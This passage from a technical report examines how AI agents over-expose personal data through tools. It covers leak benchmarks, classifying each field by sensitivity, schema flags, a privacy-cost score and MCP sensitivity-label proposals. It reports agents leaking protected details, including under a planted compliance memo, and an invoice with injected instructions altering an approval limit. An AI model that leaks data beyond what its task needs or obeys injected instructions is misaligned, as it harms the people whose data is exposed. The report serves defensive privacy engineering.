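All five programs ran the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the differences between them must come from the software around the model. Claude Code over-exposed data in 11.67% of requests and Codex in 33.60%. The researchers suggest that the programs differ in how much retrieved text they keep, summarise or pass to the next tool. A company can therefore reduce over-exposure by switching programs, even if it cannot change the model. But no program eliminated it, and Claude Code still over-exposed data in 27.80% of requests involving social platforms.

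These rates cover only data sent out, so they miss cases where an agent reads a salary without sending it anywhere. They also leave out data that agents pass as arguments to tools on the user's own side, but *ToolMinimize* covers excess arguments in general.

### Do newer models do better?

The models in *PrivacyPeek* and *AgentSCOPE* date from 2025 or earlier. The best evidence on newer models comes from *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested models released between February and September 2026. It ran 936 tasks in 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, on 12 combinations of a model and an agent program. The data was again synthetic.

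In one task, a recruiter asks for an email updating the hiring manager on job candidates. The source documents mention that a candidate disclosed a 2017 misdemeanour in a background check, which the hiring manager has no right to know. An agent running GPT-6 Astra included the misdemeanour in the email.

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the lowest leak rate, at 32.5% of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 94.4%. Both completed nearly all their tasks, so competence doesn't explain the difference. The researchers had checked that the permitted information was enough to complete each task. As in *AgentRaft*, the leak rate also depended on the software running the model. The same Claude model leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw. Over five attempts at each task, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in 46.0% of tasks.

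Guo and colleagues measured these rates on tasks that were likely to produce leaks. They first gave every candidate task to an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol and kept only the ones in which it leaked data. They also worded the requests to encourage oversharing without asking for it directly. In the hiring example, the recruiter wants a complete email that uses the source's own wording. The rates are therefore most useful for comparing agents, and are a poor guide to how often leaks would occur in ordinary work.

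On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of the credit card details and 29.4% of the Social Security numbers they were supposed to protect, but 84.7% of personal preferences. They protected data that looks sensitive on its own much better than data that is sensitive only in context. An agent would probably protect Maureen Tait's national ID number better than her manager's note that she has asked about part-time hours, even though she might mind a leak of the note more.

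The study measures whether agents disclose protected data, not whether they take in more than they need. The protected data was placed in the same documents that the agent had to read for the task, so even a careful agent would take it in. Neither this study nor Wang and Zhang's shows how often GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 would ask for every field when one would do.

### Who decides what a task needs?

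Every rate in this section depends on someone's judgement of what the agent needed. *PrivacyPeek* makes that judgement for each of its tasks. Guo and colleagues used language models to decide which facts an agent should protect, then had a person check 157 of them. The person agreed in 94.3% of cases, but the disagreements were reasonable. For example, the person thought hotel staff might need to know some of a guest's preferences, and a scholarship committee might need an applicant's detailed academic record.

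*Capable but Careless* (2026), another test of this kind, notes that such judgements vary between cultures, organisations and users. It also cautions against reading its leak rates as estimates of real-world harm, because it used deliberately difficult scenarios in a controlled environment. The exposure rates in *PrivacyPeek* need the same caution, since every task put unnecessary sensitive data within the agent's reach. A company whose server returned only the necessary fields would see a far lower rate with the same models.

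The data an agent needs can also change with the request. An agent looking up Maureen Tait's office doesn't need her manager's notes, but one helping her manager plan next month's rota might need the line about part-time hours. A model has to infer this from each request. The company already knows that a colleague looking for her desk should never receive the notes, so it can set that rule once, in advance.

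## How should a tool's fields be classified by sensitivity?

A company that wants to set such rules in advance has to classify its fields one at a time, because whether a field appears on the page is a poor guide to whether it needs protection. The directory page omits both Maureen Tait's salary and her approval limit, though only the salary needs to be hidden from her colleagues. Treating every hidden field as secret would needlessly stop them from reading the limit, and wouldn't specify who may change it.

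Fields shown on the page can also be sensitive. Everyone can read job titles, but if the purchasing software lets anyone with the title "Finance director" approve payments, a clerk who can change their own title can approve payments too. Sensitivity also depends on how much data the tool returns. One name and office help an employee find a colleague's desk, but a complete list of names, titles and offices would help a fraudster impersonate a manager.

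Many organisations sort their data into levels such as public, internal, confidential and secret. Levels are easy to remember, but someone cleared for one level is usually allowed to read everything below it. The directory's salary and notes fields can't be ranked this way. The payroll manager needs salaries but should not read managers' notes, while Maureen Tait's own manager needs the notes but may have no right to her exact salary.

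### Six questions about each field

A more useful classification records the answers to six questions:

1. Who may read the field?
2. Who may set it?
3. Who supplies a new value: the user, the model or the server?
4. Who may filter or sort by it?
5. Where may it be sent?
6. May it appear in logs?

The second and third questions are separate because a person with permission to set a value may not be the source of that value. For example, a finance manager may be allowed to set approval limits. If the manager's agent reads an invoice with planted instructions and sets a limit of £90,000, the request has the right permission, but the figure came from an attacker. The company could require the manager to type the limit into a form instead.

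Some values should come from the server. When Maureen Tait corrects the office listed in her own record, the server can identify the record from her login, so the tool doesn't need an `employee` parameter. GitHub's server could have identified the owner of a new key the same way.

The fourth question includes sorting because the order of a list can reveal information even if the values are hidden. For example, a clerk who can sort the Leeds staff by salary can tell who earns more than they do. Nobody should be able to filter or sort by a field they are not allowed to read.

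The fifth question covers the model as well as people and other tools. For example, a company may let a payroll manager see a salary in a panel but prefer to keep it out of the model's context, where the model could copy it into another tool's arguments.

The company can log an event without logging the value involved. A log should probably record that the payroll manager looked up Maureen Tait's salary, but it doesn't need the figure. For a change to her approval limit, it should include the old and new figures, because an investigator would need them to reverse a fraudulent change. The company should be as careful with logged arguments as with logged results. If a log held the eight filters that revealed her salary and the names each one returned, a reader could work out the salary even though no entry states it.

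### The staff directory, field by field

The table gives one reasonable set of answers for the directory. "Model" in the sixth column means the context of a model working for someone who may read the field.

| Field | Who may read it | Who may set it | Who supplies a new value | Who may filter or sort by it | Where it may be sent | What logs may hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | All staff | HR | User | All staff | Model, company tools, business contacts | The value |
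| `job_title` | All staff | HR | User | All staff | Model, company tools, business contacts | The value |
| `office` | All staff | The employee, HR | User or model | All staff | Model, company tools | The value |
| `salary` | The employee, payroll | Payroll | User | Payroll | Reader's screen, payroll system | A record of access |
| `national_id` | The employee, payroll | HR | User | Nobody | Reader's screen, payroll system, tax authority | A record of access |
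| `manager_notes` | The line manager | The line manager | User or model | Nobody | Model | A record of access |
| `approval_limit` | All staff | Finance | User | Finance | Model, purchasing system | Old and new values |

The last four rows all differ from one another, though the page hides all four fields. The approval limit has one of the loosest rules for reading and one of the strictest for writing. Only finance may filter by it, because a list of everyone with a high limit would help a fraudster. This slows an attacker but doesn't stop one, since a script could still look up employees one at a time.

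If salaries are kept from the model, the payroll manager can't ask the assistant who in Leeds is underpaid. A company that wants answers to such questions could add "Model" to the salary row, accepting that an attacker who manipulates the manager's agent may then get the figures.

Parameters that don't correspond to stored fields need to be classified too. For example, the model can reasonably choose `max_results`, but the company should cap it well below 200.

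### Label the data, not the page

If the classification exists only in the directory page's code, the developer of the next tool may never see it. Attaching it to the database column lets every program that reads the column use the same rule. Google Cloud's *Introduction to column-level access control* describes how this works in BigQuery, a database service for analysing large amounts of data. An administrator attaches a *policy tag* to a column and specifies who has access to that tag. When someone queries the column, BigQuery checks whether they are authorised. Google also offers a service that helps administrators find columns that need tags by scanning tables for data that looks sensitive.

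Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud adds BigQuery governance tags in preview*, reports that Google introduced another tagging system in July because policy tags were too limited for more complex data environments. Administrators can arrange the new tags in a tree up to five levels deep. The directory's owner could create a broad "pay" tag with narrower tags for salaries and bonuses under it.

These tags mainly address the first question. According to Google Cloud's *Impact on writes from column-level access control*, BigQuery doesn't check policy tags when a program streams new rows into a table through its usual interfaces. A tag that stops clerks from reading approval limits would therefore not stop a program with write access to the table from streaming in new limits.

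Labelling a whole column is also imprecise for free text. The manager's notes contain a remark about part-time hours today and might mention an illness tomorrow, so the column's class has to suit the most sensitive thing a manager is likely to type there.

The company also needs a rule for unlabelled fields, and the safe one is to give them the strictest class. Suppose a developer adds a `disciplinary_record` field and forgets to classify it. If unlabelled fields are open by default, every lookup returns the record and nobody may notice for years. With the strict default, the field is missing from a page that needs it, which is annoying, but someone in HR complains and the developer adds the label.

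Common schema formats do the opposite. JSON Schema (2020), the standard used for the input schemas in this report's examples, has labels for fields that callers shouldn't change or shouldn't receive. Omitting either label has the same effect as setting it to false, so an unlabelled field is unrestricted.

Labels can also disappear when a table is reloaded. Portable, which sells software for copying data into BigQuery, explains that a full refresh replaces a table's schema with a new one derived from the source. If the new schema has no policy tag for a column, the column loses its existing tag. Portable offers a setting that preserves tags, but the setting needs two permissions that Portable's standard account lacks. An overnight copying job could therefore remove the restriction on salaries without anyone intending it.

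Developers should therefore check the classification whenever a schema changes. An automated test can reject a release if a field has no class, but it won't catch a change in what a field means. For example, if HR starts entering remote workers' home addresses under `office`, the field's name and type stay the same, but all staff can now read where those colleagues live.

### Values made from other values

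Removing a protected field doesn't help much if another value reveals it. For example, salary can be calculated from a bonus that is a fixed share of it, and an average over a group of one is that person's exact value. A derived value should therefore start with the same class as its source data. If it has several sources, each of its rules should be as strict as the strictest version of that rule among the sources.

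Terraform, a program that sets up servers and databases from written instructions, follows this rule. HashiCorp's *Manage sensitive data in your configuration* gives the example of a connection string, a line of text containing a database's address, username and password. If the developer marks the password as sensitive, Terraform treats the whole string as sensitive.

Applied literally, the rule would also cover every answer a model writes after reading a salary, since any of those answers might draw on it. Employees would soon stop using an assistant restricted this way, so companies need a way to deliberately release some derived values, such as the average salary of 300 people.

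A coarser value is not always safe to release. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a test in which agents could not send a customer's income but could send a product tier based on it. The tier was "standard" for $75,000, "premium" for $175,000 and "luxury" for $275,000. The test was only a control to check that the researchers could detect the influence of income. It used only three incomes, so anyone who knew the mapping could work out the exact income from the tier. A salary band of £20,000 to £40,000 would reveal much less about Maureen Tait if most of her colleagues were also in it.

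### What existing flags mean

Developers already have several flags for marking fields as sensitive or restricted. Many of them only affect what appears on a screen.

JSON Schema's `readOnly` flag means that the program in charge of the data manages the value and should ignore or reject attempts to change it. The `writeOnly` flag means that callers can send the value but never get it back, as with a password. These flags would suit several fields in the directory, but they only describe how the server should behave and do not enforce that behavior.

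The OpenAPI Initiative's *OpenAPI Specification v3.2.0*, a widely used standard for describing APIs, adopts both flags but makes checking them optional, so software treats them differently. Newtonsoft's *JSchemaWriteOnly Property*, the documentation for a program that checks data against schemas, notes that the write-only flag does not affect validation. OpenAlchemy's *Write Only*, from a library that connects OpenAPI schemas to databases, uses the flag to mark an employee's passport number as a value the server should not return. A developer who moved an unchanged schema from one program to another could therefore lose the protection.

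OpenAPI also has a `password` format, which the specification defines as "a hint to obscure the value". APIMatic's *Support Added for Password Format in API Transformer for OpenAPI* suggests using it to mark sensitive properties such as card details and Social Security numbers, but also calls it a hint for user interfaces. A server could mark Maureen Tait's national ID number this way and still send it to every caller.

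The OpenAPI Initiative's *Extension Field Registry* lists a newer label with an even more reassuring name, `x-sensitive-data`, which masks a value in documentation and in panels for trying out an API. According to the registry, the masking affects only the display, so real calls still carry the real value, and a reader can click to reveal it. One option replaces the value with a short fingerprint so that readers can tell when two values are equal. That may be fine for a long access token, but the directory has only 256 possible salaries. If the fingerprint used no secret key, a clerk could compute the fingerprints of all 256 and find the match.

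Terraform's `sensitive` flag hides a value from its normal command-line output and web interface. Terraform still saves the value in its *state file*, where it records what it has built. HashiCorp's *Handling sensitive values in state* confirms that the flag does not encrypt or obscure the value there, so anyone who can open the file can read it. The `terraform output` command normally shows "(sensitive value)" in place of a password, but it prints the password in plain text when someone adds the `-json` or `-raw` option. An agent that runs commands has good reason to add `-json`, because structured output is easier to process.

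| Flag | What it does | Can the value still reach a caller? |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnly` | Tells callers that the server should ignore or reject changes | Yes, by design |
| `writeOnly` | Tells callers that the server should never return the value | Yes, if the server's software ignores the flag |
| `format: password` | Suggests that a screen obscure the value | Yes |
| `x-sensitive-data` | Masks the value in documentation and test panels | Yes |
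| Terraform `sensitive` | Hides the value in normal output | Yes, through the state file or `-json` |
| Terraform `ephemeral` | Leaves the value out of state and plan files | Only while Terraform is running |

The `ephemeral` flag in the last row does more than hide a value. HashiCorp added it in Terraform 1.10 for values that Terraform should use and then discard, so there is no saved copy for anyone to find. It is less convenient than `sensitive` because Terraform restricts where a developer can refer to an ephemeral value.

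None of these flags can express a rule such as "payroll may read this and clerks may not". They can carry part of a classification from one program to another, but the company still has to record the full classification and make the server apply it. Contributors to the Model Context Protocol have proposed adding sensitivity labels to the protocol, but a host would have to decide whether to trust them.

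### A score for each tool call

Another approach is to calculate how much each tool call would expose. *ToolMinimize*, a conference paper from August 2026, describes software that sits between an agent and its tools. It looks for sensitive items in each call's arguments, calculates how much private information they would expose, and rewrites the arguments before the tool receives them. It can delete a value, make it less precise, shorten it or replace it with an invented one.

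The software sorts sensitive items into ten categories, each with a sensitivity from 1 to 4. The categories draw on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

| Category | Sensitivity | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct identifiers | 4 | Social Security number, email address, phone number |
| Health | 4 | Conditions, medications |
| Financial | 4 | Account numbers, income |
| Quasi-identifiers | 3 | Age, postcode, occupation, date of birth |
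| Location | 3 | Street address, GPS position |
| Relational | 3 | Family, associations |
| Behavioural | 2 | Habits, substance use |
| Temporal patterns | 2 | Schedules, routines |
| Intent | 2 | Inferred goals and plans |
| Implicit context | 1 | What the circumstances imply |

A *quasi-identifier* is a detail that doesn't identify someone alone but may do so in combination with others. The cost of a call is a sum over the sensitive items in it:

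```text
privacy cost = sum of (sensitivity × exposure × necessity)
```

*Exposure* depends on who runs the tool. It is 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device, 0.5 for a remote tool from the same provider, and, for an outside company's tool, 0.8 with a data-processing contract or 1.0 without one. *Necessity*, despite its name, is 0 if the tool needs the item and 1 if it doesn't, so necessary data adds nothing to the cost.

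In the paper's main example, a user asks about the weather near their oncologist, and the agent sends the weather service the full name and address of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The software finds the name of the hospital, which implies a health condition, as well as a street address and a postcode. The service has no contract and needs only the city:

```text
hospital name    4 × 1.0 × 1 =  4
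street address   3 × 1.0 × 1 =  3
postcode         3 × 1.0 × 1 =  3
                        total  10
```

The software replaces all this with "New York, NY", which the service does need. The cost falls to 0, and the user still gets the forecast.

The paper first measured the problem on 20 everyday tasks. Between 81% and 88% of tool calls included at least one unnecessary sensitive item, depending on the model. Telling the models to protect privacy lowered this to 36.0% for GPT-4o and 50.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to 76.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. All three models came out in 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a current agent would make the same mistake.

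The rewriting results are more useful because the software works on calls from any model. In the table, "valid" means that the rewritten arguments still fit the schema and include the minimum the tool needs.

| Test | Reduction in privacy cost | Valid calls or tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 307 calls from three real models | 81.2% to 92.0% | 100% |
| The same, with GPT-4o judging each item | 85.1% to 95.6% | 100% |
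| 60 of the paper's own tasks, with simulated models | 73.6% | 100% |
| 50 tasks in the style of another privacy test | 89.1% | 60% |

The basic version usually takes about two milliseconds per call, and querying GPT-4o adds roughly 800 milliseconds. On 25 schemas without special labels from public MCP servers, the software reduced the cost by 79.0%.

Removing sensitive data can leave a call valid but useless. When the researchers ran 20 tasks against imitation services, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were requests for directions from which the software had removed the address. The software also altered arguments in two of 20 harmless tasks. But its basic version found fewer than half of the direct identifiers, and anything it misses goes to the tool unchanged. The reported reductions in exposed data count only the data it detected.

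### Where the score goes wrong

The formula assumes that a tool either needs an item or doesn't. In the weather example that is not quite true, since the tool needs a location but not such a precise one. The paper handles this with a label in the tool's schema, `minimum_necessary`, which specifies that a city is enough. Few tools will have the label. Without it, the software treats required parameters as necessary and optional ones as unnecessary. The location is a required parameter, so under this rule the hospital's name and address would count as necessary. The same call can therefore receive very different scores:

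| Circumstances of the weather call | Privacy cost |
|---|---|
| As in the paper | 10 |
| The weather company signs a data-processing contract | 8 |
| The weather tool runs on the user's device | 2 |
| The schema has no `minimum_necessary` label | 0 |

The last row is the most worrying, because the weather company still learns about the cancer hospital. The software has special rules for weather tools, so it might rewrite the location anyway, but the score would not indicate a risk.

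An attacker could exploit this assumption. The organisation-chart company that wants salaries could list `salary` as a required parameter, which would lower the field's score from 4 to 0. The software flags a schema as suspicious if its developer labels every field as necessary, but adding one optional parameter would probably avoid that check. The recipient of the data should not decide which fields are necessary.

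Emails pose a similar problem because an email tool needs a message body, so the basic version counts everything in the body as necessary. In one test, 18 of 73 calls scored 0, and all 18 were emails or messages. Some bodies mentioned a recent job loss that had nothing to do with the task. Asking GPT-4o about each item fixed this, but it again meant relying on a model's judgement. *Need to Know* (2026), which rewrites users' questions before they reach a remote model, also divides details into essential and non-essential. It acknowledges that this division oversimplifies norms that come in degrees and depend on the recipient's role and purpose. *Say Something Else* (2026) instead asks how much detail is enough for the recipient. For example, a manager may need to know that someone will be absent on Tuesday, but not that the reason is chemotherapy.

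Adding up the items' scores also ignores what a recipient can learn by combining them. A name and a diagnosis score 8 whether they go to the same company or to two different ones, but the first case is much worse because the company can connect them. *ToolMinimize* acknowledges that it doesn't model such combinations, and argues that the effect is limited because a typical call has only two categories of sensitive data. But two categories are enough to connect a name with a diagnosis. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) makes a related criticism of an earlier privacy test, which judged each field on its own without considering what the recipient could infer.

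Adding up the scores also lets several small items outweigh a serious one. Three facts about someone's routine would total 6, more than a Social Security number at 4. The sensitivity levels are debatable too. Substance use scores 2, half the score of an email address, even though the paper places it under the GDPR article that gives special protection to data such as health records.

The researchers varied the formula's weights in 110 ways, and the ranking of the privacy tools they compared never changed. This is good evidence that the score can be used to compare one defence with another, but not that a call with a high score is worse than a call with a low one. When three language models rated the harm in the 73 calls, their ratings had a correlation of −0.26 with the basic score and 0.04 with the improved version, which is close to no relationship. The models rated nearly everything as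 serious, which makes a strong correlation hard to achieve, so this test doesn't show whether calls with higher scores are more harmful.

The directory's owner could use the score to decide which tools to examine first, but shouldn't use it to decide who has access. A salary sent to a tool on a clerk's own computer would score only 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, but the clerk still has no right to see it. The score also doesn't cover changes to data, such as an agent raising an approval limit.

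### Does sensitivity belong to the field at all?

A more basic objection to any list of sensitive fields, including the directory's table, is that sensitivity can't depend on the field alone. It is appropriate for payroll to confirm Maureen Tait's salary to a mortgage lender if she has asked it to, but it would be inappropriate for payroll to email the same figure to an organisation-chart company.

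The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed this idea into a theory called *contextual integrity*. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argues that protecting privacy means collecting and distributing information in ways that suit the setting and follow its norms. As Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, explain, the theory describes each flow of information with five parameters. For the mortgage they would be:

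| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Sender | The payroll department |
| Recipient | The mortgage lender |
| Subject | Maureen Tait |
| Type of information | Salary |
| Transmission principle, or the terms of the transfer | At her request, to check her income |

Leaving out any of the five makes the question unanswerable. For example, "May payroll disclose a salary?" has no general answer because it doesn't specify who would receive the information or on what terms.

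Surveys support the theory. In *Measuring Privacy*, Martin and Nissenbaum (2016) asked 569 people to rate short scenarios that differed in who received information and what they did with it. Both strongly affected whether the use of "sensitive" information met people's expectations. Martin also found support in surveys about mobile phones, in which 1,915 people rated 77,480 scenarios.

The objection matters more for agents, because they often hold data for one purpose while working on another. Dong and colleagues tested this with customer profiles containing a person's age, gender, income and occupation. Agents could read the profile but were not authorized to include it in a product offer. In most versions of the test, a memo supposedly from a compliance team claimed that the offer needed these details. In 60 of 120 sessions, the agent put at least one of the four details into the tool's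 arguments, and in those sessions it included more than three on average.

How often agents leaked data varied with the wording of the privacy rule. They leaked in 20 of 30 sessions with no visible rule, in 14 of 30 when the rule named the forbidden fields, and in 8 of 30 when it also specified the purpose and destination and took precedence over any memo. Under this last rule, two DeepSeek models never leaked, while three Claude models (the newest was Sonnet 4.6) leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. The comparison between models is weak because each had only six sessions per rule. The results still suggest that a rule about purpose and destination works better than a list of forbidden fields, and that the model should not be the only thing applying it.

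Dong and colleagues propose checking five things before a tool call goes ahead: where the data came from, what it is, the purpose, the destination and the parameter that would carry it. The directory's classification can accommodate most of this by turning "where may it be sent?" into a list of permitted flows. The full entry for salary might look like this, in a format invented for the example:

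```json
{
  "field": "salary",
  "read": ["self", "payroll"],
  "set": ["payroll"],
  "supplied_by": ["user"],
  "filter": ["payroll"],
  "send_to": [
    {
      "recipient": "payroll_system",
      "purpose": "monthly_pay"
    },
    {
      "recipient": "mortgage_lender",
      "purpose": "income_check",
      "condition": "employee_requested"
    }
  ],
  "log_value": false
}
```

The organisation-chart company isn't on the list, so the salary can't go there, even if the company's schema requires it. The condition on the lender must depend on something the server can check, such as a request that Maureen Tait made while logged in. If the server accepted the agent's word that she had asked, an attacker could get the agent to say so.

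Computer scientists have long written rules like this. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) credits Barth and colleagues with first expressing the theory's norms in formal logic, using norms taken from legislation. A more recent alternative is to let a model judge each case. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a form-filling assistant that notes who is involved, the type of data and the purpose before deciding whether to share each field. This reduced leaks, and the assistant still completed its forms. Unlike a fixed list, it can handle requests that nobody anticipated, but it can also make mistakes that the list would avoid.

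Shvartzshnaider and Duddu would not accept either version as a full application of the theory. They criticise researchers, including the designers of the form-filling assistant, for reducing the theory to preventing leaks. They also argue that following the law is not enough, because a legal practice can still violate people's expectations. The theory requires asking whether a new flow of information is legitimate, including who gains and who loses from it. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) similarly objects that attempts to apply the theory tend to fix the norms in advance, taking them from laws, surveys or the researchers' own judgement.

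This criticism is fair, and a table of permissions can't fully answer it. The table can record that payroll may send salaries to a lender, but not whether it should. It can still make the decision visible. If unlisted flows are blocked by default, someone has to ask for the organisation-chart company to be added, and a person responsible for pay data can refuse. Without that block, an agent can copy salaries into any available parameter without anyone being asked.

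People also differ about what they are willing to share. Martin and Nissenbaum found broad agreement about what counts as a violation, but *Say Something Else* cites research in which people often disagreed. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that the acceptable level of disclosure can vary between users in the same context. The directory's rule that all staff may see everyone's office would suit most employees, but the classification should let an employee withhold their office from colleagues if an abusive former partner works at the company.

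## Can a client rely on the sensitivity labels a server declares?

A classification helps only the programs that can read it. The directory's owner may have marked the salary field as more sensitive than the office field, but the host receives both as ordinary values in a result. The server could pass the classification on by attaching a label, which the Model Context Protocol calls an *annotation*. The protocol's documents usually call the part of the host that receives it the client.

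### Four hints about behaviour

The standard has had annotations for tools since March 2025. They consist of a display title and four true-or-false values. The last two columns show accurate values for two of the directory's tools.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | `get_employee` | `update_profile` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | True | False |
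| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite data | True | Not relevant | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Not relevant | True |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems, such as the internet | True | False | False |

The defaults are cautious. If a developer leaves out all four annotations, the host should assume that the tool may overwrite data and contact outsiders. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the Model Context Protocol's blog, reports that many servers have no annotations and that hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. Even the protocol's own example server had annotations on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, according to *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026).

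Some hosts act on these labels. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) reported in March that Visual Studio Code's Copilot ran tools labeled read-only without asking the user, and that Claude Code ran several such tools at once to save time. ChatGPT's developer mode showed a "WRITE" badge on any tool without a read-only label.

None of the four hints describes how sensitive the data is. The hints on `get_employee` are all correct, and they make it look like the safest kind of tool, so a host might well run it without asking the user. The tool returns the whole record, including the salary. Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) makes the same point about a read-only tool that reads login details from local files.

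The hints also apply to a whole tool, not to individual parameters, so `update_profile` has the same labels whether the agent is changing Maureen Tait's office to York or her approval limit to £90,000.

A server can also label the content of a result, but as of late November 2026, the Model Context Protocol's draft specification defines such labels only for the intended audience, the priority and the time of the last change.

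### Proposals for sensitivity labels

Developers have wanted more than this from early on. In February 2025, bilby91 (2025), in *[proposal] Add sensitive flag for the Tool*, suggested a flag for tools whose operations need extra security, and several formal proposals have followed.

SEP-1913, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations", is the most relevant to the directory because it would label the data in a result. Its authors are Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, and according to Hungerford and colleagues it grew out of gaps that the two companies found when running MCP in production. Morrow's summary, posted as SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, lists five labels for results:

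- `sensitiveHint`, which can be low, medium or high
- `privateHint`, for private data
- `openWorldHint`, the existing label, now applied to a result
- `maliciousActivityHint`, for signs of an attack
- `attribution`, which records where the data came from

A server could separately label each item in a mixed list, such as search results. Requests could also carry labels, which would give the receiving server some information about the data behind each call.

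SEP-1560 would add a label called `secretHint`, presumably for passwords and similar secrets. SEP-1984 proposes a broader set of tool annotations for governance and for the user interface. Jonathan Hefner, one of the protocol's maintainers, objected that an early draft of SEP-1984 did not make clear how a host would behave differently on receiving the new annotations. Whether a host would behave differently is a good test for any sensitivity label, because a label such as "contains pay data" has no effect unless a host acts on it.

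A related proposal, SEP-1862, would let a server label each call separately instead of giving the whole tool one label. Before making a call, the host would send the server the intended arguments and get back labels for that call. The directory server could then return milder labels for a change of office than for a change of approval limit, and the host could ask for approval only for the more sensitive change. SEP-1913 would use the same mechanism to label data before a call retrieves it.

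### One salary, four calls

SEP-1913 also has rules for what happens to labels as a conversation continues. As Dumbris describes them, sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall, a true-or-false label stays true once any result has set it, and the list of sources keeps growing:

```text
sensitivity = highest level so far
private     = true if any result so far was private
attribution = every source so far
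```

Suppose the payroll manager looks up Maureen Tait's salary through the assistant. The labelled result might look like this, in a layout invented for the example:

```json
{
  "structuredContent": {
    "name": "Maureen Tait",
    "salary": 31
  },
  "annotations": {
    "sensitiveHint": "high",
    "privateHint": true,
    "attribution": ["staff-directory"]
  }
}
```

The manager then asks for some other things, ending with an update to the organisation chart, which another company runs. The host keeps a running record of the labels:

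| Call | Labels on the result | Host's record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| List the staff in Leeds | Low, not private | Low, not private |
| Look up Maureen Tait's salary | High, private | High, private |
| Check the Leeds office's opening hours | Low, not private | High, private |
| Update the organisation chart | None yet, because the host stops to check | High, private |

The harmless result in the third call does not lower the record, because the salary is still in the model's context. Before the fourth call, the host compares the record with the label on the chart tool. In *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, gyorgy gives the example of a rule against sending private data to open-world tools, which a host could apply here. The chart tool is open-world, so the host would block the call or show the manager the arguments and ask whether to proceed. A manager who saw the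 arguments might notice if the model had filled in the tool's salary parameter.

This check has an advantage over telling the model not to reveal sensitive data, because the host applies the rule in ordinary code, which text planted in an email cannot override.

It would also cause many false alarms. If the fourth call had been a search for trains to Leeds, the host's record would have been the same, so the host would have stopped that call too. A payroll manager who looks up salaries all day would get a prompt before every web search and would soon approve the prompts without reading them. The host could search the arguments for the salary instead, but "31" might be a date, and the search would miss the salary if the model wrote it as "just over thirty thousand". Some research systems reduce false alarms by tracking individual values instead of whole conversations.

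The host also has to decide what counts as a session. The July 2026 revision of the standard removed sessions from the protocol. The Model Context Protocol's *Sessionless MCP* explains that hosts had used them inconsistently. Some opened a new session for each tool call, while others shared one across every conversation in a window. If each call had its own session, the salary's label would disappear before the chart call, and if all conversations shared one, the label would restrict unrelated conversations. The sensible choice is to keep the record for as long as the salary, or anything derived from it, remains in the context. If the host carries a summary into a new conversation, it should carry the labels too.

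Labels on requests also carry a risk. If the host marks its call to the chart company as coming from a session with private data, an honest company can refuse data it should not have, but a dishonest one learns that the agent has private data it could ask for.

### Where the proposals stand

None of these labels was in the standard by late November 2026. The table combines information from the March blog post, the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* as of July, and the protocol's index of proposals as of 26 November.

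| Proposal | March 2026 | July 2026 | 26 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1913, trust and sensitivity | Draft | Draft | Not in the index |
| SEP-1984, governance | Draft | Draft | Not in the index |
| SEP-1560, `secretHint` | Proposal | Not in the charter's list | Not in the index |

A proposal has the status "draft" if it has a sponsor and "proposal" if it doesn't. The November index lists only final and accepted proposals, so the maintainers had not accepted any proposal missing from it, but they had not necessarily rejected it either.

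SEP-1560 seems the least likely to go forward. Under the Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal without a sponsor becomes dormant after 180 days. SEP-1560 was probably submitted by September 2025, since proposals with higher numbers date from that month. Unless someone has sponsored it since March, it is probably dormant by now, though a new sponsor could revive it.

The Model Context Protocol interest group that studies annotations can make recommendations but cannot change the standard. In late November, its charter still listed as an open question whether results should carry annotations at all, and SEP-1913 is based on the premise that they should. A proposal also needs a working prototype and votes from more than half of the core maintainers.

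Work on a prototype for SEP-1913 has begun. In April 2026, kapil8811's *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK* offered a Python kit that attaches labels, carries them from one tool to the next and applies policies to them. The kit distinguishes kinds of data, such as health records, financial data and login details, and levels of severity for an action's outcome. These categories go beyond the five labels in Morrow's summary, so the design may still be changing. In June, the readme of the group's shared repository, Model Context Protocol's *experimental-ext-tool-annotations* (2026), still contained only a heading.

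A company that runs both the host and the server does not have to wait. `_meta` accepts custom keys, provided that each begins with a name the company controls:

```json
{
  "_meta": {
    "com.example/sensitivity": "high"
  }
}
```

The company's own host can read this key and apply the rule about outside tools. Hungerford and colleagues recommend this for trying out a label before proposing it. But an off-the-shelf host will ignore a key it doesn't recognise, so the label would have no effect if an employee connected the directory to a different assistant.

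### What use is a label if the server may lie?

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this question when reviewing the original annotations. Spahr-Summers wrote that the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but that it was hard to see how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer, who wrote the proposal, thought clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title.

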